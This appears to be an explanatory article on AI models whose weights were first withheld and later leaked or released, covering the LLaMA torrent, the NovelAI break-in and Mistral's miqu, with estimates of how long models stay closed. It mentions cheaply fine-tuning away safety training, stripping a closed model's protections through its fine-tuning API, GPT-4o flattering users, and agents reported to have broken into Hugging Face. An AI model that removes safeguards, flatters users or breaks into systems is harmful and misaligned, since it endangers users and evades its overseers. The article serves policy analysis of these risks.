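# Leaks and later open releases of AI models first deployed as closed

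## What closed and open weights are, and how to time a closed release

Some companies that develop AI models publish the model's files for anyone to download. Others keep the files on their own servers and sell access, so a customer can type a question and read the answer without having the files. A few send the files only to approved researchers.

Since 2019, a number of AI models that were initially restricted have become public, either because someone with access leaked the files or because the developer later released them. How long this takes matters for policy, because several proposals for managing AI risks treat a model that stays on its developer's servers as less dangerous than one that anyone can download.

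### Weights and what their holder can do

The files hold the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) defines weights as the parameters that set how a model prioritises different parts of its input. To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through a long series of multiplications and additions, and turns the result back into text. A large model has hundreds of billions of weights. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion. *Beyond Release* (2025), by Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, calculates that these need at least 810 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each. Storing each weight with fewer bits, called quantisation, shrinks the files but loses some quality. At 8 bits the same model needs 405 gigabytes, and either version fits on one consumer disk drive.

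A model has open weights if anyone may download them, under whatever licence. It is closed if the developer withholds the weights from the public. People normally use a closed model through an app or an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model running on someone else's servers. "Open weights" does not mean "open source". Most developers who publish weights keep the training code and data to themselves, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the scientific evidence on AI risks.

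An API customer gets answers, and the provider decides which version of the model gives them, what it will refuse and when the service ends. Someone with the full set of weights can run the same version indefinitely and can also change it, usually by fine-tuning, which is further training that alters a finished model's behaviour at a small part of the original cost. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) adds that, without the developer's knowledge, a holder can merge the model with others, build it into software that acts on its own, and pass the result on. Some companies also offer fine-tuning through an API, but the job runs on the provider's machines, where the provider can inspect it and cut the customer off.

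Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to run the model, and cannot easily rebuild it. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost at least \$200,000 at early 2025 prices, excluding servers, so a student who downloads the weights may only be able to run the model on rented machines. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) notes that an organisation can keep training an existing model but cannot retrain it from scratch with a different mix of data unless the developer also releases the training materials.

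### Which safeguards need the developer

Some safeguards are part of the weights. A developer trains the model to refuse certain requests, and every copy of the weights includes that training. But the training is fairly easy to undo. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from a 70-billion-weight version of Meta's Llama 2-Chat for under \$200 of computing. Harmless fine-tuning can also weaken refusals unintentionally.

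Other safeguards surround the model and work only while the developer, or a company acting for it, runs the service. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) lists filters that screen requests and replies, identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse, and the enforcement of usage rules. Someone running a private copy can leave out the filters, and nobody monitors the traffic. When Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, but a developer has no account to ban when someone runs a downloaded model.

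Hosting also lets a developer correct a mistake after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its closed models, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose weights OpenAI published later that year. If evaluators had found the same fault in that model, OpenAI could have issued a better version but could not have replaced the copies already downloaded.

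The host of a closed model can notice misuse and act on it, but this does not make closed models safe. People get around their refusals with carefully written prompts, and Toh and Jain describe researchers who stripped the protections from a closed model through its own fine-tuning API. Tse, Galeev and colleagues acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that an API provider sees little of what customers do with the answers. Closed models' safeguards can also block legitimate work. CBS News reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate because the safeguards on leading closed models had blocked the analysis.

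### Release modes, from API only to open weights

A release mode is the way a developer gives others access to a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, argued against treating the choice as simply open or closed. She drew a gradient with six levels of access, based on systems publicised between 2018 and 2022. In her gradient, outside research gets easier and control gets harder as access widens.

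| Level | What outsiders get | Example | Who holds the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | At most an announcement or selected results | Google's Imagen | The developer |
| Gradual or staged | Access that widens over time | OpenAI's GPT-2 | Depends on the stage |
| Hosted | A simple interface on the developer's servers | Midjourney | The developer |
| API | Requests from the customer's own software, sometimes fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 | The developer |
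| Downloadable | The weights, with some other components held back | Meta's OPT-175B | Everyone who downloads them |
| Fully open | Weights, data, code and documentation | BigScience's BLOOM | Anyone |

At several of these levels, a developer can also choose whether to open access to the public or limit it to approved people. This choice matters most for downloads. A developer can revoke access to an API, but everyone who receives gated weights, meaning weights given only to approved recipients, holds a full copy, so many people are in a position to end the restriction. Solaiman counts gating as a barrier but calls it unreliable as a technical mechanism for downloadable models, because researchers share things within their own circles and the developer cannot see them do it. For understanding how weights become public, the gradient reduces to three levels: API only (including hosted apps),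 gated weights and open weights.

Solaiman's gradient places each system by its original release method, so GPT-2 appears under staged release although anyone can download it today. A classification made on launch day can therefore be wrong a year later. Solaiman notes such changes, including the move of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2 from hosted to API access after seven months.

Some developers plan from the start to move a model from closed to open. In a staged release, access widens step by step, and *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) includes a version in which a developer publishes the weights only if no substantial harm has appeared over a sufficient time on an API. The closed stage is then a test, and a developer that releases the weights after a few uneventful months is following its plan. A leak can end the closed stage early. Stability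 AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion through a hosted service, intending to release the weights later, but they leaked 12 days into the hosted stage.

### Why publication is final

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot recall them afterwards. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can delete the files, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats this as a significant barrier for casual users who would not know where else to look. But people who have already downloaded the files keep their copies and can upload them elsewhere. A company that hosts a model can fix it for all its users at once, whereas people running their own copies have to choose to install the new version, and those who removed the safeguards on purpose will not install it.

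Once weights are published, one model that passed a safety evaluation also becomes many fine-tuned, merged and quantised descendants that nobody evaluated. Toh and Jain argue that we can infer little about these descendants from the original result. Weights can't be recalled once they are out, so a closed release can end only once, even if a leak is followed by a takedown. This makes the length of a closed release easier to measure.

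### Why the length of a closed release matters

Some proposals would apply looser limits to models offered only through an API. Tse and colleagues hold that proprietary models can tolerate higher risk thresholds, because restricted access and built-in safeguards absorb some of the risk. That is a notable concession, since their framework comes partly from Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models itself (the other partner is Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation). Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, put the same thought into a formula:

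E[H under release condition r] = s × E[H]

Here E[H] is the expected yearly harm a model adds when anyone can use it through an API, and s is a multiplier that depends on how the developer releases it. The multiplier is 1 for a public API and lower for an API limited to vetted customers. It can be higher than 1 for open weights, because people can copy the model and remove its protections. Anterola and colleagues offer their numbers only as illustrations.

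The formula has no term for time, but the result depends on how long the weights stay closed. Suppose, for illustration, that closed weights have s = 1, open weights have s = 3, and a model matters for 24 months. If its weights stay closed for 18 of those months, the average multiplier is (18 × 1 + 6 × 3) / 24 = 1.5. If they stay closed for only 6, it is (6 × 1 + 18 × 3) / 24 = 2.5. A regulator who classified the model as "API only" at launch and never updated the classification would have used 1 in both cases.

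The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that leading closed models are less than a year ahead of leading open ones. If that is right, releasing a model's weights after two years adds less than releasing them on the first day would have, because open models can already do much the same by then. So keeping a model closed may do some good even if its weights later become public, provided it stays closed long enough. The case for lighter duties weakens most for models whose weights come out within months.

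### Defining the closed period

A model's closed period runs from its first use outside the developer to the day anyone can download its weights, even if few people own the hardware to run them. If the developer announced the model but let nobody outside use it, the period starts at the announcement.

People often lump together three events that have different effects on this clock:

- **A leak.** Someone passes on the weights without the developer's permission. This ends the closed period. It need not involve a break-in, since a recipient of gated weights can do it with a file upload. That may be why the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could state that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, although leaks had happened by then.
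- **A later release of the same model.** The developer publishes weights that it had been withholding. This also ends the closed period, usually on a date that is easy to establish.
- **A new open model from a developer that keeps its old ones closed.** The closed period of the old models carries on. OpenAI's publication of gpt-oss-120b did not make GPT-4o downloadable.

Imitation by another company does not end the closed period either, because the original weights remain private. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, observed during the negotiations over the EU's AI Act that other providers often imitate models offered through an API and release their imitations openly. Those releases may matter a great deal for risk.

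The start of a model's closed period is harder to date than the end, because a developer may announce the model one month, let selected testers try it the next, and open it to paying customers later still. Counting from the announcement gives the longest period, and counting from general access gives the shortest. It is more sensible to count from the first outside use, including any limited preview, because that is when people outside the company begin to depend on the developer's controls.

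The weights that become public may differ from the served version, which is the exact set that users reached through the service. They may be a base checkpoint, saved after the first, general stage of training and before any tuning for dialogue or safety. They may also be a quantised copy or an older version that the service no longer uses. Product names don't reliably identify a particular set of weights. For example, OpenAI changed the weights behind the name GPT-4o and then changed them back.

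An invented model, Heron, shows how much the choice of start and end events matters. Its developer announces it on 10 January, gives testers a preview on 10 February and opens the API to everyone on 10 April, using the same weights throughout. On 10 May the developer publishes the weights of Heron Mini, a separate, smaller model. On 10 June an employee leaks Heron's base checkpoint. On 10 August the developer moves its customers to an improved version, Heron 1.1, and on 10 October it publishes the original Heron's weights.

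| Clock starts at | Heron Mini published (a different model) | Base checkpoint leaked | Original served version published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, 10 January | 4 months | 5 months | 9 months |
| Preview, 10 February | 3 months | 4 months | 8 months |
| General access, 10 April | 1 month | 2 months | 6 months |

Under the definition above, the served version of Heron had a closed period of eight months, although someone could cite other real dates to support a figure of one month or nine. The leak at four months also needs recording, because from that day outsiders could fine-tune the base checkpoint into a working assistant, perhaps not as good as the original but free of its developer's controls. The Heron Mini column is irrelevant to this calculation. Heron 1.1 went into service in August and is still closed.

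The last difficulty is that models like Heron 1.1 are still closed, so only a minimum length is known for their closed period. Leaving them out makes closed periods look shorter than they are. For example, suppose that of ten models launched two years ago, three became public after 2, 6 and 10 months and the other seven remain closed. The three average 6 months, but a typical model in the group has been closed for at least 24 months. Treating the seven as if their closed periods had ended today is also wrong, because it records a minimum as a final figure. A better measure is the share of models still closed at a given age, counting only models launched at least that long ago. In this example, the share is nine out of ten at three months and seven out of ten at a year.

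## The LLaMA leak of 2023

LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced on 24 February 2023, stayed closed for about a week. Access was gated: Meta sent the weights to researchers whose applications it approved, and did not offer the models through an app or an API. By 3 March, anyone could download the weights from a file-sharing network. The leak is therefore evidence about what happens when many outsiders hold copies, but much weaker evidence about models whose weights never leave the developer's servers.

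### From application form to torrent

LLaMA came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta used the words "publicly releasing" in its announcement, *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), but only the code for running the models was open to everyone. Academics, industry research laboratories and people working in government or civil society had to apply for the weights, which Meta granted case by case under a licence that ruled out commercial use. Meta argued that too few researchers had full access to large models, which held back work on bias, toxic output and false information. It presented the licence and the approvals as a way to prevent misuse.

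The models were unusually good for their size. The accompanying paper, *LLaMA*, reports that the 13-billion-parameter version could run on a single graphics processor and beat OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than ten times larger, on most benchmarks. All four models were base checkpoints, with no tuning for dialogue. They continued whatever text they received, so a user had to type the beginning of an answer instead of a question.

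On 3 March a user of the message board 4chan posted a torrent of the weights, according to The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*. A torrent lets people download a file in pieces from one another, so no central server has to hold it. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) puts the post on a Thursday, which would make it 2 March, and mentions only the smallest and largest versions. Matthew Di Ferrante, a machine learning engineer, compared the leaked files with the ones Meta distributed to approved researchers and told The Verge that they matched.

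Someone also filed a pull request (a proposed change to a project's files, which the owner can accept or reject) on Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reports that the proposed change was to add the torrent link. Another pull request followed on 4 March, with links to copies on Hugging Face.

Meta would not tell The Verge where the leak came from. The most detailed account is from Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who helped spread the files and who published his side of an interview under the name shawwn. He said that someone Meta had approved leaked the files and accidentally left their personal download link inside the torrent. Presser used the link to download the weights directly from Meta at 220 megabytes a second. At that speed, all four sizes, about 236 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, take roughly 18 minutes.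 He then told everyone about the link, and Meta shut it off within two hours. Presser started working on a replacement and 90 minutes later had a mirror running on another company's storage service. Even if some of his details are wrong, the torrent was already spreading without his help.

The closed period lasted seven days if counted from the announcement, and less if counted from when the first applicant received the weights.

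### Why gating fails with many recipients

Even if almost every recipient is trustworthy, a gate with enough recipients will probably fail. Suppose a developer sends weights to n recipients, and each of them leaks with probability p, independently of the others. One recipient keeps the weights private with probability 1 − p. All of them do so with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times, which gives

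P(at least one leak) = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If 1,000 people receive a model and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking it, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Both inputs are assumptions. Nobody has measured how likely a recipient is to leak, and two US senators were still asking Meta in June how many researchers it had approved. The table gives the result for other assumed values.

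| Recipients | p = 0.01% | p = 0.1% | p = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A developer with ten recipients can vet them fairly loosely. With 1,000, keeping the overall risk of a leak below 5% would require p, the chance that any given recipient leaks the model, to be about one in 20,000. An application form probably can't establish that about anyone.

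The chance of no leak is higher than the formula gives if most recipients share the same attitude to openness, because their decisions are then linked. But one approval may cover a laboratory where a dozen people can copy the files, so the real n may be larger than the number of approvals. Personal download links may lower p, because a leaker risks being caught. Presser thought that Meta could identify the leaker by matching the link in the torrent against its records, but it could do so only after the weights were out.

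For an API-only model, n is the number of staff and contractors who can access the weights. Customers aren't included because they never receive a copy, so a developer can add a million of them without raising the risk of this kind of leak. If a developer gives a customer the weights, n includes that customer too. In 2024, for example, an employee of one of Mistral's customers leaked the model known as miqu.

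### What the takedown requests achieved

Meta did not deny the leak. In a statement to Vice, quoted in *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, the company acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy as a balance between responsibility and openness. It added that it had shared earlier language models in the same way.

At the same time, Meta tried to get the copies removed. On 6 March it asked Hugging Face to take down pages that hosted LLaMA, and Hugging Face complied. A Hugging Face employee posting as osanseviero publicly announced one such request in *Legal issue(s)* and invited Meta and the page's owner to comment there.

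Meta then sent GitHub a notice, dated 20 March 2023, claiming that Presser's repository infringed its copyright. The repository contained a script for downloading the weights from elsewhere. Meta's agent stated that most of the copies other users had made of the repository infringed in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories. These were copies of a short script, and removing them did not affect the weights on the mirror or in the torrent.

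GitHub later restored the script. According to Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, which relays reporting by Business Insider, the user had filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. Meta appears to have taken no further legal action. GitHub's *Guide to submitting a DMCA takedown notice* explains that after a counter-notice under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), the US law behind these notices, the company restores the content within 10 to 14 days unless the complainant goes to court. Meta would therefore have had to sue to keep the script offline, and a lawsuit could have raised the question of whether model weights can be copyrighted at all.

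The requests may have discouraged casual users, but they did not make LLaMA private again. In January 2024, ten months after the leak, Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Generative AI admissibility and infringement in the two US class actions* (2024) described the leaked models as still circulating.

A takedown notice works only if a host can delete the file and has a reason to comply. This is true of GitHub and Hugging Face, but a torrent has no such host because every downloader can supply the file to others. A faster response would not have helped much either. If Presser's timings are right, Meta closed the exposed link in under two hours, but a replacement was available the same night.

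### What people built within weeks

At first the leaked files were of little use to most people. Stella Biderman, director of the non-profit research lab EleutherAI, told The Verge that most people lacked the hardware to run the largest version. Users also complained of poor output. Presser traced much of the problem to the default settings in Meta's code, which let the model repeat itself endlessly, and got far better text after changing them.

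The smaller models could soon run on ordinary computers. On 10 March, a week after the torrent, the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, free software that made this possible through quantisation, which stores each weight in fewer bits. At 16 bits per weight the 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes, more than many laptops could spare, but at 4 bits it takes up about 3.5. By 13 March people had the smallest model running on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap hobbyist computer, though the software developer Willison called it "glacially" slow. A day later, in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*, he reported one second per token (a word or part of a word) on an older Pixel 5 phone. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the 13-billion model running on a MacBook with 64 gigabytes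 of memory and the 65-billion model on a single data-centre processor.

The other barrier was that LLaMA did not follow instructions. On 13 March, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford University showed in *Alpaca* how cheaply someone could change that. They used one of OpenAI's models, through its API, to generate 52,000 instructions with matching answers. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on these examples, so that it learned to answer a request instead of continuing the text. The examples cost under \$500, according to Stanford CRFM (2023), the research centre that hosted the project. The training took three hours on eight data-centre processors and cost less than \$100.

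Taori and colleagues found that Alpaca behaved much like text-davinci-003, a commercial OpenAI model of the time. This finding is preliminary, because five student authors did the human evaluation themselves and tested only single exchanges, not long conversations. The cost result is more solid. It shows that anyone with the base checkpoint could get a usable assistant for about the price of a cheap laptop, without Meta's involvement.

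Vicuna appeared on 30 March. The Vicuna Team (2023) made it by fine-tuning the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA, for about \$300, on conversations that people had shared through the website ShareGPT. The team reported that Vicuna reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality, as judged by OpenAI's GPT-4, but called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific". Unlike Stanford, which held back Alpaca's weights while it talked to Meta, the team published Vicuna's weights for non-commercial use.

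In his interview of 6 March, Presser, an enthusiast, guessed that a research group would work out how to turn LLaMA into something like ChatGPT within a year or so. Alpaca, a rough version of such a model, appeared a week later.

It is harder to say how much of this work depended on the leak. Stanford could have built Alpaca without it, since university researchers were among the people Meta intended to approve. Gerganov's software, however, was useful only to people who had the weights, and Meta had set up its approvals to keep most hobbyists out. The leak therefore probably mattered most because it let more people take part.

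### The harms people predicted, and what evidence followed

Most of the early warnings were about fraud and spam. Jeffrey Ladish, a cybersecurity researcher, told his followers to expect large amounts of personalised spam and phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords or sending money). Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research organisation, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up "in the worst place of all", arguing that the public still had little access to the model but any malicious actor who looked for it could find it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, worried more generally that because nobody fully knew what such models could do, each one in wide circulation raised the odds that someone would find a dangerous ability in it.

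Others doubted that the leak would lead to much harm. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, researchers quoted by The Verge, said that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but that there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count student cheating or error-filled AI journalism, because these were not intended to cause harm.

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the chair and ranking member of a US Senate subcommittee on privacy and technology, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. They accepted that open models help research and competition. But they argued that Meta should have known LLaMA would spread, given how little protection it had, and that the company appeared to have done no meaningful risk assessment. They asked how Meta had vetted applicants, what it had done to track the copies, and whether it had considered offering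 an API or a restricted environment on its own machines instead. Zuckerberg declined to comment for VentureBeat's article *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*, while Meta reaffirmed its commitment to open science. Critics quoted in the article saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI.

The senators' evidence of actual misuse, three months after the leak, was thin. They mentioned people using LLaMA to write dating profiles and automate conversations on Tinder, and they noted that Stanford had taken down its Alpaca demonstration after it gave false and troubling answers. (Taori and colleagues also mention the cost of hosting it.) The senators also reported that LLaMA would write a note posing as someone's son in need of money, which ChatGPT refused to do. That shows LLaMA could help a fraudster, but not that any fraudster used it.

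In one clearer case of offensive use, users prompted a chatbot on the messaging service Discord to produce hate speech. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer, had built the chatbot on the 13-billion-parameter model. But according to *Runaway LLaMA*, Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, even this case would have been possible without the leak.

Nobody seems to have counted the scams, spam or malware that people made with LLaMA. A count would have been difficult because developers have no usage logs for private copies, and a phishing email gives no reliable sign of which model wrote it. The lack of documented cases is some evidence against large and obvious harm from LLaMA, but it can't rule out a moderate increase in ordinary fraud.

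The harm attributable to the leak is only the harm that would not have happened without the leaked weights. A raw count of harms would not have measured this, because criminals could already try ChatGPT, which the senators said people had misused for malware, phishing and financial fraud. The open models BLOOM and GPT-NeoX-20B also predated LLaMA. Isolating the leak's effect became nearly impossible once Meta published a stronger model that summer.

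Biderman expected the leak to damage trust between companies and academics and to make companies more reluctant to share. That may have happened elsewhere, but Meta soon shared more.

### Llama 2 and the leak of Llama 3.1

On 18 July 2023, four and a half months after the leak, Meta released Llama 2 in partnership with Microsoft. It came in sizes of 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, with versions tuned for chat. Meta no longer limited the weights to researchers, and the licence allowed many commercial uses, although it still banned some applications. Llama 2 was a new model, trained on 40% more data than its predecessor. Its release did not open the original LLaMA, whose weights had already become public through the leak on 4chan.

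The leak probably contributed to Meta's decision to release its models openly. By the summer of 2023, Meta had seen programmers improve its model for free, and had seen its approval process inconvenience honest applicants without keeping the model from anyone else, so returning to gated access would have brought it few benefits.

But Meta already had its own reasons to release models openly before the leak. In 2022 it had let anyone download the smaller versions of an earlier language model, OPT, although researchers had to apply for the largest, OPT-175B, much as they later did for LLaMA. When Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, it also argued for wider access. Clark wrote in the days after the leak that Meta was using open access to set itself apart from its competitors. The senators cited a statement by Meta's chief AI scientist that open models were key to the company's commercial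 success. In its reply to the leak, however, Meta defended its approval process and did not hint at a change of policy. The order of events fits both explanations, and deciding between them would require internal records of when and why Meta chose to open Llama 2. The public evidence supports, at most, the conclusion that the leak made an already attractive choice easier. Meta kept publishing weights up to Llama 4 in April 2025, a year before it launched Muse Spark as a closed model.

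Open release did not end the leaks, but it made them matter less. In July 2024, users of 4chan and Reddit reported that a base version of Llama 3.1 405B had appeared as a torrent the day before its launch. Meta published the weights on 23 July as planned. If the report was accurate, the leak made the weights public only about a day early, and few people who downloaded them that day would have had the hardware to run them.

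## Leaks from paid services: NovelAI in 2022 and Mistral's miqu in 2024

Meta gave LLaMA to researchers for free, but NovelAI and Mistral were running paid services when some of their model weights leaked. NovelAI sells subscriptions to tools for writing stories and generating images. In October 2022, days after NovelAI launched its image generator, someone broke into its code repository, and copies of its image model were soon circulating. Mistral, a French AI company, had given a model to a few early customers, and an employee of one of them leaked it in January 2024.

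NovelAI had built its leaked model on the image generator Stable Diffusion, and Mistral had built its own on Meta's Llama 2. Anyone could already download both base models, so the public gained only each company's extra training from the leaks.

### The break-in at NovelAI

Anlatan, the Delaware-based company that owns NovelAI, launched the service's image generator on 3 October 2022, six weeks after Stable Diffusion came out. The model was very good at anime pictures, which brought in a rush of users from Japan and South Korea and angered many artists there. NovelAI soon had to pause the service for emergency maintenance. Nieman Lab's *AI-generated art sparks furious backlash from Japan's anime community* (2022) attributes this to the spike in traffic and a hacking incident.

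On 6 October NovelAI announced on Twitter that someone had hacked Anlatan's GitHub repository and that its source code had leaked. iiab.live's *NovelAI*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, quotes the Japanese news site Gigazine on the announcement. It also quotes ASCII.jp, which dated the leak to 8 October and reported two months later that the code was probably genuine but that nobody had disclosed how the hacker got in.

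The announcement, as reported by Gigazine, mentioned source code but not weights. The evidence that weights also leaked comes from Anlatan's copyright complaints. In a notice that GitHub filed under 30 November, Anlatan (2022) asked GitHub to remove a repository and 23 copies made by other users. It complained that this was the second time it had found the same user distributing "our model and development code". The repository contained part of NovelAI's backend software and links for downloading the rest. Another complaint concerned a file on Google Drive. A Hugging Face thread titled *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い* quotes Anlatan objecting to "leaked checkpoint" files, which contain saved weights.

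The NovelAI leak is hard to reconcile with the International AI Safety Report 2026, which states that there was no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Anlatan announced a break-in and then declared, under penalty of perjury, that other people were distributing its model without permission. The report may cover only the most advanced models, or may treat a theft as confirmed only if the company says outright that an intruder took weights. Even so, someone probably did break into Anlatan and take a model.

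The small size of NovelAI's model would have made it easier to copy. Stable Diffusion 1.4, which NovelAI started from, has roughly a billion weights, or about 2 gigabytes at 16 bits each. Anyone able to copy the company's source code could also copy a file of that size.

File size also offers a quick check on reports of later breaches. In May 2026 a hacking group called TeamPCP offered to sell 450 code repositories that it said it had stolen from Mistral, for no more than \$25,000. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that the files total about 5 gigabytes and include code for training and running models. Mistral confirmed that the hackers had compromised a code management system, but denied that they had reached its hosted services or research environments. Five gigabytes can hold 2.5 billion weights at 16 bits each, so the files could have included a very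 small model but none of Mistral's large ones.

NovelAI's closed period began on 3 October 2022. If the weights were leaked with the source code, it lasted between three and five days. The strongest dated evidence that the model itself was circulating is Anlatan's notice of 30 November, which sets an upper limit of 58 days. The period was probably close to the lower end of that range, because by then Anlatan had already caught the same user once and at least 23 people had copied the repository.

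### Copies, mixtures and takedowns

It is much harder to establish which later image models contain NovelAI's weights. In the Hugging Face thread, one user accuses the publisher of Anything V3, another anime model, of building on the leak, and another user dismisses the comments as spam. The accusation may be true, but the thread is poor evidence for it.

Hobbyists often merge image models, which makes it difficult to prove which models a new one came from. A simple way to merge two models with the same structure is to average their weights one by one. Where one model has 0.20 and the other has 0.40, an even mixture has 0.30, so the new file isn't a copy of either original. Someone with all three files could check whether every weight in the new one is halfway between the other two. But that pattern fades if the publisher merged several models and trained the result further. Resemblance alone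 proves little, because any two models based on Stable Diffusion will have a lot in common.

Removing files from their original host doesn't get rid of them either. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined a 4chan community that uses AI to make sexual images of people without their consent. On one platform where its members shared models, almost all the models had first appeared on Hugging Face or Civitai, a similar site for image models. In 63.0% of cases, the model had disappeared from its original site at least once but was still available through other links. The study collected only working links and would have missed any model that had vanished completely, so this figure isn't the failure rate of deletion. It does show that deletion often fails when a community wants to keep a file. The study recommends that platforms concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication.

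### NovelAI's own release of its old weights

Soon after the break-in, NovelAI published a technical explanation of how it had altered Stable Diffusion. One change was to take the output of the text encoder, which turns a written prompt into numbers, from its second-to-last layer instead of its last. Anyone running a copy of the model needs to know this, because the wrong setting gives worse pictures. People with the leaked code could presumably have found it there.

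NovelAI later released the weights of its first image models itself. NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* lists two anime models and a beta model for drawing animal characters, all of which the company had withdrawn from its service. On its page for the larger anime model, NovelAI calls it "our oldest anime model" and offers it for research and personal use. The download leaves out the text encoder, which users can copy from Stable Diffusion 1.4. The weights were on Hugging Face by 11 September 2024, when TheFresh (2024), in *Update README.md*, suggested minor corrections to the page.

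The official release therefore came at most 23 months after launch. It gave people a lawful copy, but the leak had already ended the closed period. NovelAI doesn't state whether the files it published match the ones that leaked. They are probably from the same generation, because the image service was three days old when the company announced the hack. The company has also released the weights of its second anime model.

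NovelAI's business survived the leak. *Improvements to SDXL in NovelAI Diffusion V3* (2024) reports that the third version was producing 4.8 million images a day. By the fourth version, NovelAI was training its own models from scratch instead of building on Stable Diffusion. A newer edition of NovelAI's *Image Generation Models* describes a fifth version, trained for 268,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's B200 chips. NovelAI may still have lost subscribers in the first months after the leak, but no public figures show how many. The leaked files did not change while the paid service improved, so they became a weaker substitute each year.

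### How miqu appeared

On or about 28 January 2024, a user called Miqu Dev uploaded a language model named miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. An anonymous user, possibly the same person, posted the link on 4chan that day. The upload did not name a developer, but its instructions gave the prompt format used for Mistral's models. Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JPMorgan Chase, wondered whether "miqu" was short for "MIstral QUantized". VentureBeat reports that others suspected a rogue employee or customer, or thought that Mistral had leaked the model on purpose. Mistral had previously released its open model Mixtral as a torrent with almost no explanation, which made a deliberate leak more plausible.

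Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed on X that the model was the company's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" for leaking a quantised and watermarked copy. He said it was an old model that Mistral had retrained from Llama 2 as soon as it had its full computing cluster, so that it could start working with selected customers quickly. Mistral had continued training Meta's weights instead of starting from random ones.

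Mensch also said that the main training had finished on the day Mistral released its first open model, Mistral 7B (27 September 2023). *Mistral 7B* (2023), a paper published that October, reports that this small model beat the 13-billion-weight Llama 2 on every benchmark it compared. Mistral could therefore train a good model of its own, but training one ten times larger from scratch would have taken much more time and computing power.

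These dates mean that miqu was closed for at most about four months, if Mistral gave customers the model only after the main training had finished. The exact length depends on when the first customer received it, which Mensch did not reveal.

This leak also differed from NovelAI's in that nobody had to break into the company, since the customer already had a copy of the weights. By Mensch's account, Mistral had distributed the model "quite openly", so the calculation for LLaMA about many recipients applies here too.

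Mensch proposed an edit to the model's Hugging Face page, titled *Might consider attribution*, but didn't ask for the files to be removed. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* interpreted the edit as a joke and reported that there was no sign Mistral planned to remove the model. A Hugging Face user requested its removal in a report titled *Ethical issue(s)*, arguing that leaving it up would discourage companies from sharing their work. Others replied that they would upload it again or put it on a torrent.

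Mistral lost little by being relaxed about the leak. The model was old, and a takedown would probably have achieved as little as Meta's requests had. The company also gained goodwill, as dozens of users in the attribution thread praised its reaction, often while asking for the uncompressed weights. One user objected that the model was stolen and still an early-access version, so it might have had serious faults that Mistral had not yet found. That concern is fair for leaks in general, because outsiders can't tell whether a company withheld a model for commercial reasons or because it hadn't finished testing it.

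### Why a compressed copy still works

Miqu has 70 billion weights. At 16 bits each, they take up 140 gigabytes (70 billion × 16 / 8 bytes). At 5 bits each, roughly the precision of the largest leaked file, they take up about 44 gigabytes.

| Bits per weight | Possible values for each weight | Size of a 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 140 GB |
| 8 | 256 | 70 GB |
| 5 | 32 | 44 GB |
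| 4 | 16 | 35 GB |
| 2 | 4 | 17.5 GB |

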